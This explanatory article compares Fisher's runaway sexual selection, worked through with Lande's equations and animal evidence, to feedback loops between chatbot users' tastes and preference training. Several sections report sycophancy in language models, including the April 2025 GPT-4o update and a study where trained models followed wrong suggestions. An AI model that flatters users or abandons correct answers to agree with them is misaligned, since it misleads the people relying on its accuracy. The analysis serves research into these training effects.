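# Fisherian runaway as a model of user tastes and preference-trained AI

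## What is Fisherian runaway, and why compare it with AI training?

Fisherian runaway is an evolutionary process in which a mating preference and the trait it favours drive each other to an extreme. The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed it in 1915 and developed it further in 1930 to explain ornaments such as the peacock's tail, which seems to slow the bird down and give it little benefit. The relation between chatbots such as ChatGPT and their users looks similar at first sight. Companies adjust these models to produce more of what people rated highly, and people who use a model every day may come to like the kind of thing it produces. If both happen, and the changed tastes shape the next model, then users' tastes and the models' traits could drive each other along without genes being involved.

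### Fisher's argument

Suppose that tail length varies a little among peacocks, and that longer-tailed males do slightly better, perhaps because only a healthy bird can grow a long tail. A hen that prefers long tails will then have slightly fitter sons than an indifferent hen, so the preference spreads. Once many hens share the preference, a long tail also helps a male win mates. A hen that picks a long-tailed male now has sons that other hens will pick, which gives her more grandchildren even after the tail has stopped being useful for anything else.

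*Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, a review by Mead and Arnold (2004), restates Fisher's point that when a female chooses a male with an extreme ornament, she will tend to have daughters with extreme preferences and sons with extreme ornaments. The sons also carry their mother's preference genes without showing them, so when they father many chicks, they spread the taste for long tails together with the tails. The preference can therefore spread even if it doesn't benefit the hens, and the more common it becomes, the more successful the trait is.

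The advantage of a long tail grows with the strength of the preference, and the preference keeps strengthening while long tails have any net advantage. Fisher concluded that, unchecked, both should advance at a rate proportional to how far they have already come, and so grow exponentially. Eventually the tail reduces survival enough to cancel the gain in mates, and the process stops. In the 1980s the biologist Russell Lande put the argument into equations and confirmed that such a runaway can occur.

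One half of Fisherian runaway, female choice selecting for a male trait, is fairly easy to test. The male long-tailed widowbird, an African species, has tail feathers about half a metre long and wings of some 15 cm. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) recounts a 1982 experiment in which Andersson trimmed some males' tails and glued the extra feathers onto others. The males with lengthened tails had more mating success, while males with shortened tails held their territories just as long. So female choice does select for tail length. The experiment does not show whether selection on tails has also strengthened the females' preference, which a runaway requires.

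Biologists still argue about how often the whole process happens. According to *Beauty beacon* (2023), they have reached no consensus on whether choosiness can be advantageous when the favoured trait carries no information except about the choice itself. Mead and Arnold note that "runaway" strictly means an ornament evolves ever faster under an ever-stronger preference. Ornaments can also become exaggerated while trait and preference approach a stable resting point ever more slowly, and Mead and Arnold think this might be the most common outcome in nature. An extravagant tail therefore doesn't prove a runaway, and neither does a genetic link between trait and preference, which, as *Darwin Versus Wallace* notes, could also be at work where the ornament advertises good genes.

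### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers. After that, they use preference training, which makes the model produce more of what people rated highly. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a short story. The model generates two candidate answers, one that praises the story warmly and one that points out a hole in the plot. A human rater reads both and marks the better one. After collecting many such comparisons, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula that connects the scores to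 the raters' choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers the first answer to the second. The logistic function, $\sigma$, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points about 88%. The developers tune the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people actually made. The formula doesn't include the raters' reasons, so if raters tend to prefer warmer answers, warmth earns a higher score whether they found those answers more accurate or just enjoyed them.

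The reward model can then score far more answers than people could read, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rejection sampling, in which the reward model filters candidate answers and the language model trains on the answers that remain. It also describes "direct alignment" methods, which use the pairs of answers without a reward model. The choice of method matters little for a comparison with evolution, because each one makes the preferred kind of output more common.

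Finally, the company releases the new version, people use it, and their reactions may feed into the next round. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in roughly a year. According to the same account, user approval is only one pressure among several, since OpenAI also rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour. In April 2025 the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT as another reward signal.

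One often discussed product of this kind of training is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user more than accuracy or good judgment supports. For example, a model may apologise and change a correct answer when the user doubts it. *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* reports this and similar behaviour in assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It also reports that, in preference data Anthropic had released, a response's match with the user's beliefs and biases was highly predictive of the raters' judgments, though truthfulness was predictive too.

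Engagement is how much people use a product, including how long they stay, how many messages they send and whether they come back the next day. A chatbot that ends every reply with an enticing question may raise engagement even when the user already has what they came for. Engagement describes users' behaviour, while sycophancy is a trait of the outputs, so in the comparison with peafowl, engagement belongs with the hens' choices. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things it checks when it tests a candidate model on a small number of users before launch, along with thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks and side-by-side preferences. This does not mean that the company trains the model to maximise use.

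### The proposed loop

The parallel with Fisher's peafowl consists of three claims, and they need separate evidence.

1. **Ratings change the model.** What people rate highly becomes more common in the next version's outputs.
2. **The model changes users' tastes.** People who have used a model with more of some trait come to like that trait more than they otherwise would have.
3. **The changed tastes enter later training.** The next round of ratings comes from people whose tastes have shifted, or from records of their behaviour.

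Any of these could be false while the others hold. Perhaps years of flattery make people tired of it, so the trait does influence taste, but against itself. Or perhaps users do grow fonder of flattery, but the company gets its ratings from hired workers who barely use the product, or keeps using a reward model it trained two years ago. A reward model reflects what raters liked when they made their comparisons, and it doesn't update as public taste changes.

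Changes in a user's tastes can technically feed back into a model. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that updates a model from a user's responses to its earlier outputs, without ratings. In one test, the researchers introduced three compatible preferences one after another, for 500 interactions each, and the model learned the new ones while retaining the old. But because the researchers introduced these shifts themselves, the test provides no evidence about whether a model can cause them.

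Users do not pass their tastes to a model through genes, but this probably doesn't rule out the comparison. In *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations*, Bailey and Moore (2012) found in a mathematical model of mate choice that a runaway can occur without a genetic link between trait and preference, provided that exposure to the males' trait strengthens the females' preference enough.

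### Why a growing trait is not enough

Fixed-taste amplification occurs when a trait grows because raters already like it, while their taste doesn't change. Explaining it requires only the assumption that ratings change the model. Much of what people might call a runaway in AI could be this simpler process.

Suppose a model goes along with 40% of its users' mistaken statements, and raters would be happiest with a model that goes along with 50%. If the raters' taste is fixed, training moves the model to 50% and it stays there. Now suppose instead that the raters' favourite level rises by five points for every ten the model rises. When the model reaches 50%, they want 55%, and when it reaches 55%, they want 57.5%. Each step is half the last, and both levels settle at 60%. The model and its users have changed each other, and all three claims are true, but there is no runaway. Runaway requires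 the raters' favourite level to rise by more than the model did. If it rises twelve points for every ten, the steps are 10, 12 and 14.4 points, and they keep growing until something else stops them.

The amount of sycophancy in a model is weak evidence of which process produced it. Raters who always pick the more flattering of two answers can push a model to the most extreme flattery it can produce, even if their tastes never change. A trait can also increase sharply when nobody has a taste for it. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with an answer suggested by "another person". They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the suggestion was right. When it was right at least half the time in training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test questions after 100 training updates. The reward was the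 same correctness check throughout, so training involved no taste that could have changed.

OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and the company's explanation doesn't require a change in users' tastes either. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check, and says user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses. Users may well have had that leaning all along.

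Theorists who study generative models retrained on their own outputs make the same distinction. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) classes several earlier analyses as having fixed preferences, whereas in its own analysis preferences change with the model. Allowing preferences to change alters where the system can settle and introduces the risks of preference drift and diversity collapse.

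Showing a runaway therefore requires measuring users' tastes as well as the models' outputs. The cleanest evidence would come from randomly assigning people to a more or less flattering model for some weeks, then asking both groups to rate the same answers. If their ratings are similar, the case for a runaway lacks evidence that using flattering models changes people's tastes, however flattering the models have become.

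### Coevolution, and the narrower claim

Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, define human-AI coevolution as a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. Their main example is the recommender system, software that suggests posts, products or routes. Developers train the recommender on users' choices, its suggestions influence the next choices, and those choices go into the next round of training. They note that suggestions have always influenced people, whether from librarians or television advertising, but argue that AI recommenders do it more pervasively, more persuasively and faster, and that they leave a complete record.

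Many loops fit this definition but are very different from Fisher's. Navigation apps, one of Pedreschi and colleagues' examples, recommend routes based on travel times, which depend on where earlier recommendations sent other drivers. This loop doesn't require drivers' preferences to change, and it can work against itself because an "eco-friendly" route stops being eco-friendly if too many people take it. Other loops do reinforce themselves, but through skewed data rather than changing preferences. In a simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues, software sent officers to the districts with the highest predicted crime. The officers recorded more crimes there because that is where they were, and those records led the software to send still more officers to the same districts.

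Companies use the word loosely too. OpenAI writes that "AI and society have co-evolved" in describing how people came to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Asking for such advice is a new use of the product, but it may or may not involve a new taste in answers.

Fisherian runaway requires much more than mutual influence. A particular trait must spread because people select for it, and the taste for that same trait must grow as a result, strongly enough that each round goes further than the last. Hardly anyone outside the companies has the data to test this. Pedreschi and colleagues call for studies that record, at every turn of the loop, what a system recommended, how users reacted, and how developers retrained the system on those reactions. Researchers normally get data on what users chose but not on the recommendations that came before, and outsiders do not know how often platforms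 retrain.

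## How does Fisher's runaway work, and when does it stop?

In Lande's 1981 model of mate choice, natural selection against a trait gets stronger as the trait grows, but so does the preference for it. If the preference strengthens more than the selection against the trait, the process runs away, with each round of change going further than the last. Lande and Arnold (1985), in *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism*, restate the model and extend it to species whose females also have a version of the ornament.

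In the model, males contribute only sperm and can mate many times. Every female finds a mate, and her taste in males has no direct effect on how many young she raises.

### Lande's model

The model follows two averages from one generation to the next: the males' trait, $z$, and the females' preference for it, $y$. For peafowl, $z$ could be tail length, counted from the length that is best for survival, so that a tail at $z = 0$ does its owner no harm. The averages change by

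$$\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2} G\beta, \qquad \Delta y = \tfrac{1}{2} B\beta$$

Here $\beta$ is the selection gradient, which measures how much a male's reproductive success rises with a small increase in tail length. $G$ is the heritable variance in tail length. If tails differed only because some males had eaten better than others, $G$ would be zero, and long-tailed males could win every mate without making the next generation's tails any longer. $B$ is the trait-preference covariance, the tendency of genes for long tails and genes for liking them to occur in the same birds. The factors of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ appear because only males grow the ornament, so selection on it acts on just one of a chick's two parents.

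The second equation contains no selection on the preference itself, because a hen that likes long tails has no more chicks than any other hen. Her taste spreads only if the genes for it tend to occur with genes for long tails. As in Fisher's argument, mate choice creates this link, even if the genes are on different chromosomes. Mead and Arnold describe how to measure the link by letting a number of males breed, then comparing the average ornament of each male's sons with the average preference of his daughters.

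The value of $\beta$ depends on how females choose. An open-ended preference is one under which a longer tail is always more attractive, however long tails already are. For that case Lande and Arnold's formulas reduce to

$$\beta = y - \frac{z}{\omega^2}$$

The term $y$ is the advantage of a longer tail in winning mates. The other term is the disadvantage in survival, which increases in proportion to the tail's distance from its best length. A larger $\omega^2$ means weaker natural selection.

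Tails stop changing when the two terms cancel, which happens anywhere on the line $y = z/\omega^2$, called the line of equilibria. If $\omega^2$ is 10, a preference of 0.5 holds the average tail at 5, and a preference of 2 holds it at 20. However far the tail is from its best length, some strength of preference will keep it there. The preference then stops changing too, since it only changes when tails do.

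A population that is off the line may move towards it or away from it. Its distance from the line is $\beta$ itself, and the equations above give the change in that distance over one generation:

$$\Delta\beta = \Delta y - \frac{\Delta z}{\omega^2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(B - \frac{G}{\omega^2}\right)\beta$$

If the bracket is negative, the distance shrinks and the population settles on the line. If it is positive, the distance grows by a constant percentage each generation, which is exponential growth. Runaway therefore requires

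$$\frac{B}{G} > \frac{1}{\omega^2}$$

For each unit that tails lengthen, the preference strengthens by $B/G$ and the pull of natural selection strengthens by $1/\omega^2$.

The table below follows three populations with $G = 1$ and $\omega^2 = 10$, so runaway requires $B > 0.1$. Each population starts with tails at their best length for survival and a slight preference for longer ones, $y = 0.1$. Since $G$ is 1, one unit of $z$ is one standard deviation of the heritable differences between males.

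| $B$ | Change in $\beta$ per generation | $z$ after 10 generations | $z$ after 50 | $z$ after 100 | Final $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.05 | −2.5% | 0.45 | 1.44 | 1.84 | 2 |
| 0.2 | +5% | 0.63 | 10.5 | 130.5 | No limit |

With no covariance, the preference stays at 0.1 and the tail grows until natural selection balances it. This is fixed-taste amplification. At $B = 0.05$ the preference doubles to 0.2 and the tail ends up twice as long, so trait and preference have clearly driven each other, but they still settle. Only at $B = 0.2$ do they run away. (The 130.5 isn't a forecast for any real bird, because the model holds $G$ and $B$ constant and no population could keep that up.)

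After ten generations, the three populations still have similar tail lengths. Someone who measured only the tails, with a little error, could easily mistake one case for another. The same would be true of a chatbot after ten updates, so it is hard to tell from a short record of a growing trait whether the trait will level off.

The same mathematics can arise without mate choice. *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* models males that signal their fighting ability to rivals, with the threat from opponents taking the place of female choice. This model also has a line of equilibria that can be stable or unstable.

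### Different kinds of preference

With an absolute preference, each female has a favourite tail length and likes males less the further they are from it in either direction. Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues (2009), in *Drift Promotes Speciation by Sexual Selection*, use this version of Lande's model. Here $y$ is the average favourite length, and the condition for runaway becomes

$$\frac{B}{G} > 1 + \alpha, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\nu^2}{\omega^2}$$

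where $\nu^2$ measures how tolerant females are of males that differ from their favourite.

This condition is much harder to meet, since the covariance has to exceed the trait's heritable variance. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the genetic correlation between trait and preference is 0.6, the lowest value that Uyeda and colleagues consider consistent with breeding experiments, the tail lengths females prefer would need more than four times as much heritable variance as the tail lengths themselves. *Darwin Versus Wallace* gives the condition for runaway as a trait-preference correlation greater than the trait's genetic variance. That version leaves out natural selection and is roughly right only for absolute preferences and small $\alpha$.

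Simulations have given mixed results. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* applied Lande's condition in each generation to the genetic values that arose in simulated populations with absolute preferences. The condition did not predict a runaway in any run. In *Evolution of female multiple mating*, preference and display ran away in replicate after replicate when neither had a cost, and stopped only at a numerical ceiling the researchers had imposed.

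Mead and Arnold list examples of both kinds of preference, including open-ended ones in cricket frogs and absolute ones in Hawaiian crickets. Which kind a species has matters a good deal, and the same question applies to people who rate chatbots. A rater who always picks the warmer of two answers has an open-ended preference, while a rater who prefers a certain level of warmth has an absolute preference.

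### Where a stable population ends up

Even without a runaway, the outcome can depend heavily on the starting point. The population in the table with $B = 0.05$ started with a preference of 0.1 and ended with a tail of 2. If the preference had started at 0.3, the tail would have ended at 6. This is a form of lock-in, because the starting point determines which of several possible end states the system settles into.

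Chance can also move a population along the line, since no force pulls it back to any particular point. Uyeda and colleagues simulated 10,000 pairs of populations for each of 324 combinations of settings, all within the stable case. The two populations in each pair started out identical and evolved separately for up to 10,000 generations. Random genetic drift alone could quickly make their ornaments and preferences so different that females from one population would rarely accept males from the other, even with an effective population size of 1,000 or more. A large difference in ornaments between two related species is therefore not good evidence of a runaway in either.

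### Does natural selection stop a runaway?

Fisher expected that the tail would eventually reduce survival enough to stop the process. In Lande's equations, the process never stops if $B/G$ is above the threshold. Natural selection against long tails gets stronger as they grow, but the preference for them gets stronger faster.

Lande and Arnold nevertheless agree with Fisher that strong natural selection may halt a runaway. To halt it, survival has to fall more steeply at extreme lengths than it does on the bell-shaped curve in their model, as it might if a bird could no longer get off the ground. Without such a limit, average survival keeps falling, and Lande and Arnold point out that the population could die out. This would happen if the average bird stopped replacing itself, even if some birds still survived and mated.

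Selection may also act on the females. Lande and Arnold mention that a female with an extreme preference may find no suitable mate. De Jong and Sabelis (1991), in *Limits to runaway sexual selection*, built this risk into a model with a mating season of limited length. Their model settles into a steady state without a runaway, even when natural selection doesn't act on the ornament. This result requires the variances and covariance in the model to settle down, which they could not prove but their simulations suggest.

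### What if choosing has a cost?

Lande's model assumes that choosing a mate does not reduce a female's fitness. Real females may spend time and energy searching and expose themselves to predators. Day (2000) reports in *Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Costly Female Preferences* that, in the standard models, if choosing reduces female fitness even slightly, the population ends up with no preference and no exaggerated trait.

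On the line of equilibria, a long tail's advantage in mating exactly cancels its disadvantage in survival, so a choosy hen's sons do no better than anyone else's. Choosing lowers her own fitness and brings no benefit to make up for it, so the preference weakens slightly. Natural selection then shortens the tails until the population is back near the line. The cycle repeats until the preference and the extra tail length both reach zero.

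It can take a very long time, though. In the case with $B = 0.05$, suppose the preference has a heritable variance of 1 and a selection gradient of $-0.001y$ acts against it. Once the population is near the line, the trait and preference in the model shrink by about 0.1% a generation, so they need roughly 700 generations to halve.

A cost also doesn't rule out a runaway. Let $H$ be the heritable variance of the preference and $-ky$ the selection gradient against it. The condition for runaway then becomes, approximately,

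$$B > \frac{G}{\omega^2} + kH$$

With the small cost above, the threshold for $B$ rises from 0.1 to 0.101, which would barely slow the runaway at $B = 0.2$. The cost would have to be about a hundred times larger to prevent it. More generally, Lande and Arnold note that direct selection on the preference replaces the line with a single equilibrium point, which may still be unstable.

Can a costly preference last without a runaway? Pomiankowski, Iwasa and Nee showed in 1991 that it can if mutations tend to damage the ornament. This seems plausible for something as elaborate as a peacock's tail, since a random change is more likely to spoil it than to improve it. Mutation then keeps pulling the average tail below the line of equilibria, where longer tails have a net advantage again. A choosy hen's sons now do a little better than average, and this can pay for her choosiness. If mutation lowers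 the average trait by $u$ each generation, Lande's equations with the cost added come to rest at

$$y = \frac{2uB}{k\,(GH - B^2)}$$

The surviving preference is proportional to the mutational bias, and it halves when the fitness loss from choosing doubles. According to *Beauty beacon*, realistic amounts of bias can maintain a preference only if that loss is very small. Day found that movement between places can have the same effect as mutation. If the best tail length for survival differs across a species' range, immigrants keep shifting the local average away from the best length for that place. Preferences that reduce fitness then evolve easily, for larger ornaments in some places and smaller ones in others.

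More complicated models have more varied outcomes. Pomiankowski and Iwasa (1998), in *Runaway ornament diversity caused by Fisherian sexual selection*, describe a runaway that ends with the preference at a stable equilibrium. Mead and Arnold review others in which trait and preference cycle, with long periods of exaggeration followed by long periods of decline. These models usually include natural selection that favours intermediate values of both trait and preference.

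### The lek paradox

A lek is a place where males gather to display and females come to choose a mate. The males provide no food, protection or parental care. If females on a lek all prefer the longest tails, then after enough generations nearly every male should carry the same genes for a long tail. $G$ falls to zero, females have no genetic differences in tail length left to choose between, and any effort they put into choosing is wasted. Yet females on real leks keep choosing, which biologists call the lek paradox.

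Lande's model avoids the problem by assuming that mutation replaces variation as fast as selection removes it. Mark Kirkpatrick's 1982 model shows more clearly what happens when variation runs out. *The Fisher process of sexual selection with the coevolution of preference strength* (Xu, Lerch and Servedio, 2023) describes Kirkpatrick's model before extending it. In this model, males either have an ornament or lack it, and females either prefer ornamented males or mate at random.

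Suppose the ornament reduces male survival by 20%, and a choosy female is three times as likely to accept an ornamented male as a plain one. The ornament then dies out if fewer than 12.5% of females are choosy, and spreads to every male if more than 30% are. Each percentage in between has its own stable mix of ornamented and plain males, and these mixes form Kirkpatrick's version of the line of equilibria. A male either has the ornament or doesn't, so the trait cannot keep growing, and Mead and Arnold note that models of this type cannot produce a runaway trait.

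Xu and colleagues let the strength of the preference evolve too. They found that stronger preferences kept replacing weaker ones as long as the population had both ornamented and plain males. If every male has the ornament, strong and weak preferences lead to the same matings, and selection between them stops. To keep some plain males in the population, the model includes mutations that destroy the ornament. Even in one of the fastest cases, with a high mutation rate of 1% and a new preference more than twice as strong as the existing one, the replacement took up to 10,000 generations. In a moderately sized population, chance would probably outweigh such weak selection.

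Researchers have proposed several solutions to the paradox. One is that ornaments depend on a male's overall condition, which so many genes affect that mutation never stops producing differences. *Beauty beacon* proposes another, in which the preferred ornament changes over time. In its simulations, choosy females pick the male who most resembles a random pattern that they can all see, and the pattern changes periodically. Females therefore start selecting for something new before any one ornament has spread to every male. Choosiness emerged and spread even when it killed more than a quarter of choosy females each generation, while females that mated at random faced no added risk of death. Choosiness is unlikely to be that deadly in any real species, but the result shows how much a fresh supply of variation helps it spread.

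### Evidence from animals

Andersson's widowbird experiment is evidence about $\beta$ but not about $B$, because gluing feathers onto a male doesn't change the genes he passes on.

Breeding experiments can show whether $B$ is positive. Researchers breed from the males with the most extreme ornaments for several generations, without selecting on the females' tastes, and then test which males the females prefer. If their preference has shifted along with the ornament, the two share a genetic link. Wilkinson and Reillo did such an experiment in 1994 with stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit at the ends of long stalks. Uyeda and colleagues cite this and six other studies, including work on guppies, sticklebacks and crickets, as evidence that female preferences respond substantially after just a few generations of selection on male ornaments.

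Other results are less clear. *Genotype-by-Environment Interactions for Female Mate Choice of Male Cuticular Hydrocarbons* tested for the link between female preference and male attractiveness in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, using waxy compounds on the males' bodies. The correlations were consistently positive, as Fisher's theory predicts, but none was statistically significant. One possible reason is that females judge males on several signals, while the study scored attractiveness on these compounds alone.

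Female taste may also be too complicated to describe with a single number like $y$. Ratterman, Rosenthal and colleagues (2013), in *Genetic Variation and Covariation in Male Attractiveness and Female Mating Preferences*, studied another fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. They found genetic differences between females both in how they ranked males and in how much they discriminated between them.

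A trait can even fail to respond to female choice at all. Roff (2025), in *The evolution of preferred male traits, female preference and the G matrix*, compared lines in which females mated with males they preferred and lines in which they mated with randomly chosen males. Females strongly preferred males that spent more time calling, so calling time should have increased. It did not change, although the volume and chirp rate of the song did. This is a problem for the simple model even if we ignore $B$, because $\Delta z = \tfrac{1}{2}G\beta$ treats the trait as if it evolved independently of the male's other traits.

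Comparing species raises another difficulty. Lande's equations work equally well in reverse. If the populations in the table start with a slight preference for shorter tails, the tails shrink by exactly as much as they grew before. Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski (2013), in *Signaling Efficacy Drives the Evolution of Larger Sexual Ornaments by Sexual Selection*, reviewed mate-choice experiments and found very few ornaments that had become smaller, even though many of the traits had room to shrink. They attribute this to larger ornaments working better as signals. If so, something outside Fisher's process strongly influences its direction.

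The evidence for a positive $B$ in at least some species seems fairly good. The evidence for runaway is much weaker, because runaway requires $B/G$ to exceed a threshold that depends on how the ornament affects survival. Mead and Arnold wrote in 2004 that field and laboratory measurements of natural selection on ornaments lagged well behind theory, and they found no data on the strength of direct selection on preferences.

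### Is Fisher's process the default explanation?

In 2010 the ornithologist Richard Prum argued that biologists should treat the models of Lande and Kirkpatrick as the null model for the evolution of ornaments. Anyone who claims that a bright tail advertises a healthy male would then have to show that it does. Until then, the working assumption would be that females like the tail but that it signals nothing about the male. *Darwin Versus Wallace* presents this proposal as a response to researchers who assume that natural selection must be the main influence on mate choice. *Effects of female preference intensity on the permissiveness of sexual trait polymorphisms* similarly suggests that the Fisher process could be called "the sexual selection null hypothesis".

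The main reason to doubt that Fisher's process is enough by itself is that choosing a mate can lower a female's fitness. Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones (2022) simulated several kinds of ornament together, some arbitrary and some linked to a male's quality. All the kinds evolved, though not equally often. As *Beauty beacon* summarises the result, arbitrary ornaments could not sustain a search for mates that greatly lowered female fitness, but they could "piggy back" on ornaments that carried information. A female who is already searching for a healthy male can also follow an arbitrary taste with little further loss of fitness.

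Mead and Arnold think textbooks are wrong to present Fisher's process and good genes as rival explanations, since both can act on the same ornament. They leave open how much good genes add. Some argue that they add little, because the benefit has to pass from preference to ornament to overall fitness, and a weak link at either step weakens the whole effect. Others reply that females can evolve preferences specific enough to avoid most of the costs, so even a small benefit could matter.

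Part of the disagreement is about whether "Fisher's process" means a genetic link between trait and preference that makes them evolve together, or a runaway. The link may well be common, but a runaway is probably rarer because, as Mead and Arnold point out, stable outcomes require less extreme genetic values. Prum's argument doesn't depend on runaway being common. In the passage that *Darwin Versus Wallace* quotes, he says traits and preferences can become much more elaborate when drift carries a population off a stable equilibrium and it evolves towards a new one.

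## What takes the place of inheritance between users and models?

In Lande's model, genes pass long tails on to the next generation and spread the preference for long tails along with them. Preference training does something like the first, since a new version of a chatbot usually keeps the traits that training has made common. But users don't inherit anything from a chatbot, so something else has to link their tastes to its traits.

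### The parallel, term by term

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that humans select among AI systems. People train models on human feedback, and they favour some commercial or open-source models over others. The selected models then interact with people at scale, which creates feedback loops. The paper proposes studying feedback training as cultural selection on AI, but it is a research agenda and contains no measurements of such a loop. The table below compares Lande's terms with this process, using agreement as the example trait.

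| Term | Peafowl | Users and chatbots | Where the parallel strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait, $z$ | Tail length | How often the model agrees with users' mistaken statements | Developers can measure the trait and train against it |
| Heritable variation, $G$ | Genetic differences in tail length | Differences between candidate answers that training can turn into lasting habits | Usually one model produces all the candidates |
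| Selection gradient, $\beta$ | Extra chicks from a slightly longer tail | Extra reward from slightly more agreement | The reward also covers accuracy, safety and other goals |
| Preference, $y$ | How strongly hens favour long tails | How strongly people favour agreeable answers | Only people who rate have an effect |
| Covariance, $B$ | Genes for long tails and for liking them occur together | Perhaps users grow fond of what they meet, or choose the model they already like | Users inherit nothing from the model |
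| Generation | From parents to chicks | One round of ratings, training and release | The same people may rate again, and some ratings are old |
| Cost of the trait, $1/\omega^2$ | Lower survival | Reward lost through mistakes, and users who leave | Developers can raise the cost at any time |

Training doesn't need a population of models, because a single model can give many different answers to the same prompt, and training can work on those differences. The users' situation does differ from that of hens. Hens in different places meet different males, whereas millions of people may meet the same new version of a chatbot in the same week. If the new version affects their tastes, it probably affects many of them in the same direction. Researchers will also struggle to find similar people who haven't used it.

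In Lande's model every hen mates, so every hen's taste counts. Suppose instead that 95 of a chatbot's 100 users don't care about flattery, five enjoy it, and those five give most of the thumbs-up clicks. The company's data will show a strong taste for flattery that hardly any of its users have. If the other 95 gradually come to like flattery but never rate anything, their new taste won't affect training, although it may affect which chatbot they pay for.

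In Lande's model, a hen's taste lasts her whole life and her daughters partly inherit it, whereas a user's taste might fade within a month. Such persistence matters a great deal in a model of dairy farming that Feldman and Laland (1996) describe in *Gene-culture coevolutionary theory*. The ability to digest milk in adulthood is genetic in this model, while drinking milk is a habit that children may pick up from their parents. If the children of milk drinkers almost always become milk drinkers themselves, the gene can often become common within 300 generations. If many of them don't, it typically needs a far larger advantage to spread. A taste for flattery likewise has to last until the next round of ratings, or the next model won't reflect it.

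The largest difference is that a chatbot's developers can reduce the weight of user ratings overnight, whereas no peacock can make tail length count for less. A runaway in a chatbot can therefore continue only while its developers have not noticed it or are tolerating it because the product is doing well.

### Do people come to like what they meet?

Exposure is the more direct substitute for the covariance. Bailey and Moore's model of a runaway without a genetic link, which the first section mentioned, relies on it. Bailey and Moore use a coefficient $\Psi$, between −1 and 1, for how much a female's preference changes with the trait of the males she meets. If $\Psi$ is 0.2, a rise of one unit in the average trait strengthens the average preference by 0.2 units. In the notation of Lande's equations,

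$$\Delta y = \tfrac{1}{2}B\beta + \Psi\,\Delta z$$

and runaway requires

$$\frac{B}{G} + \Psi > \frac{1}{\omega^2}$$

The population that ran away in the previous section's table had $B = 0.2$ and $G = 1$. A population with no covariance and $\Psi = 0.2$ would evolve identically.

Exposure can even start the process. Suppose a trait slightly helps survival and no female yet prefers it. The trait spreads, females encounter it more often, and if $\Psi$ is positive, they begin to prefer it. Agreement in chatbots might start this way, because users are often right, and when they are, a model that agrees with them gives a good answer.

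However, $\Psi$ can be negative. Bailey and Moore discuss the field cricket *Teleogryllus oceanicus*, in which a wing mutation silences the males in some populations, so that females grow up hearing very different amounts of song. Estimates of $\Psi$ across populations of this species ranged from about −0.6 to 0.4. Since even the sign of the effect varies within a species, it would be unwise to assume it for people who use chatbots.

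People also learn tastes from each other. *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (Boyd and Richerson, 1985) discusses a cultural runaway process in its chapter on indirect bias. *Model 4*, part of a tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, describes indirect bias as a preference for copying certain people, such as the successful or the old. A teenager who copies a popular friend may pick up both her clothes and her opinion of which clothes look good. The clothes and the taste for them then spread together, much as tails and preferences do in peafowl, though nobody inherits either.

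Feldman and Laland report that *Sexual selection with a culturally transmitted mating preference* (Laland, 1994) found that cultural influences on human mating preferences could produce strong sexual selection for traits such as small feet or macho behaviour. Strong selection isn't necessarily a runaway, but the result shows that a preference can have a large effect without being genetic.

Nakahashi (2017), in *Cultural sexual selection in monogamous human populations*, let people learn both the trait and the preference. Newcomers see who found a mate and who did not, and form their idea of the best trait from the averages of those two groups. If $z$ is the current average trait and $y$ is the trait that choosers currently like best, the next generation of choosers likes

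$$y' = z + m\,(y - z)$$

The multiplier $m$ depends on how newcomers weigh the popular against the unpopular. If $m$ is above 1, the newcomers' ideal is further from the average than the old ideal was, and the trait and the taste for it can run away.

Merely copying what is popular never brings $m$ above 1, because choosers can only pick from what exists, and the popular individuals fall short of the choosers' ideal on average. Suppose there are many chatbots, which agree with 40% of mistaken statements on average, and users would like 50% best. With the values Nakahashi uses for his main illustrations, the popular chatbots would average about 41% and the few unpopular ones about 16%. A new user who adopts the popular average as his ideal would want about 41%, which is closer to the existing average than the earlier users' ideal was. To want more than 50%, he would have to dislike the unpopular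 chatbots enough to set his ideal above the popular average by more than a third of the gap between the two groups. Nakahashi thinks people may do this, since they often give more weight to negative things than to positive ones.

Nakahashi also finds instability when choosers prefer unpopular partners to avoid competition. That seems irrelevant to chatbots, because one person's use of a chatbot doesn't stop others from using it.

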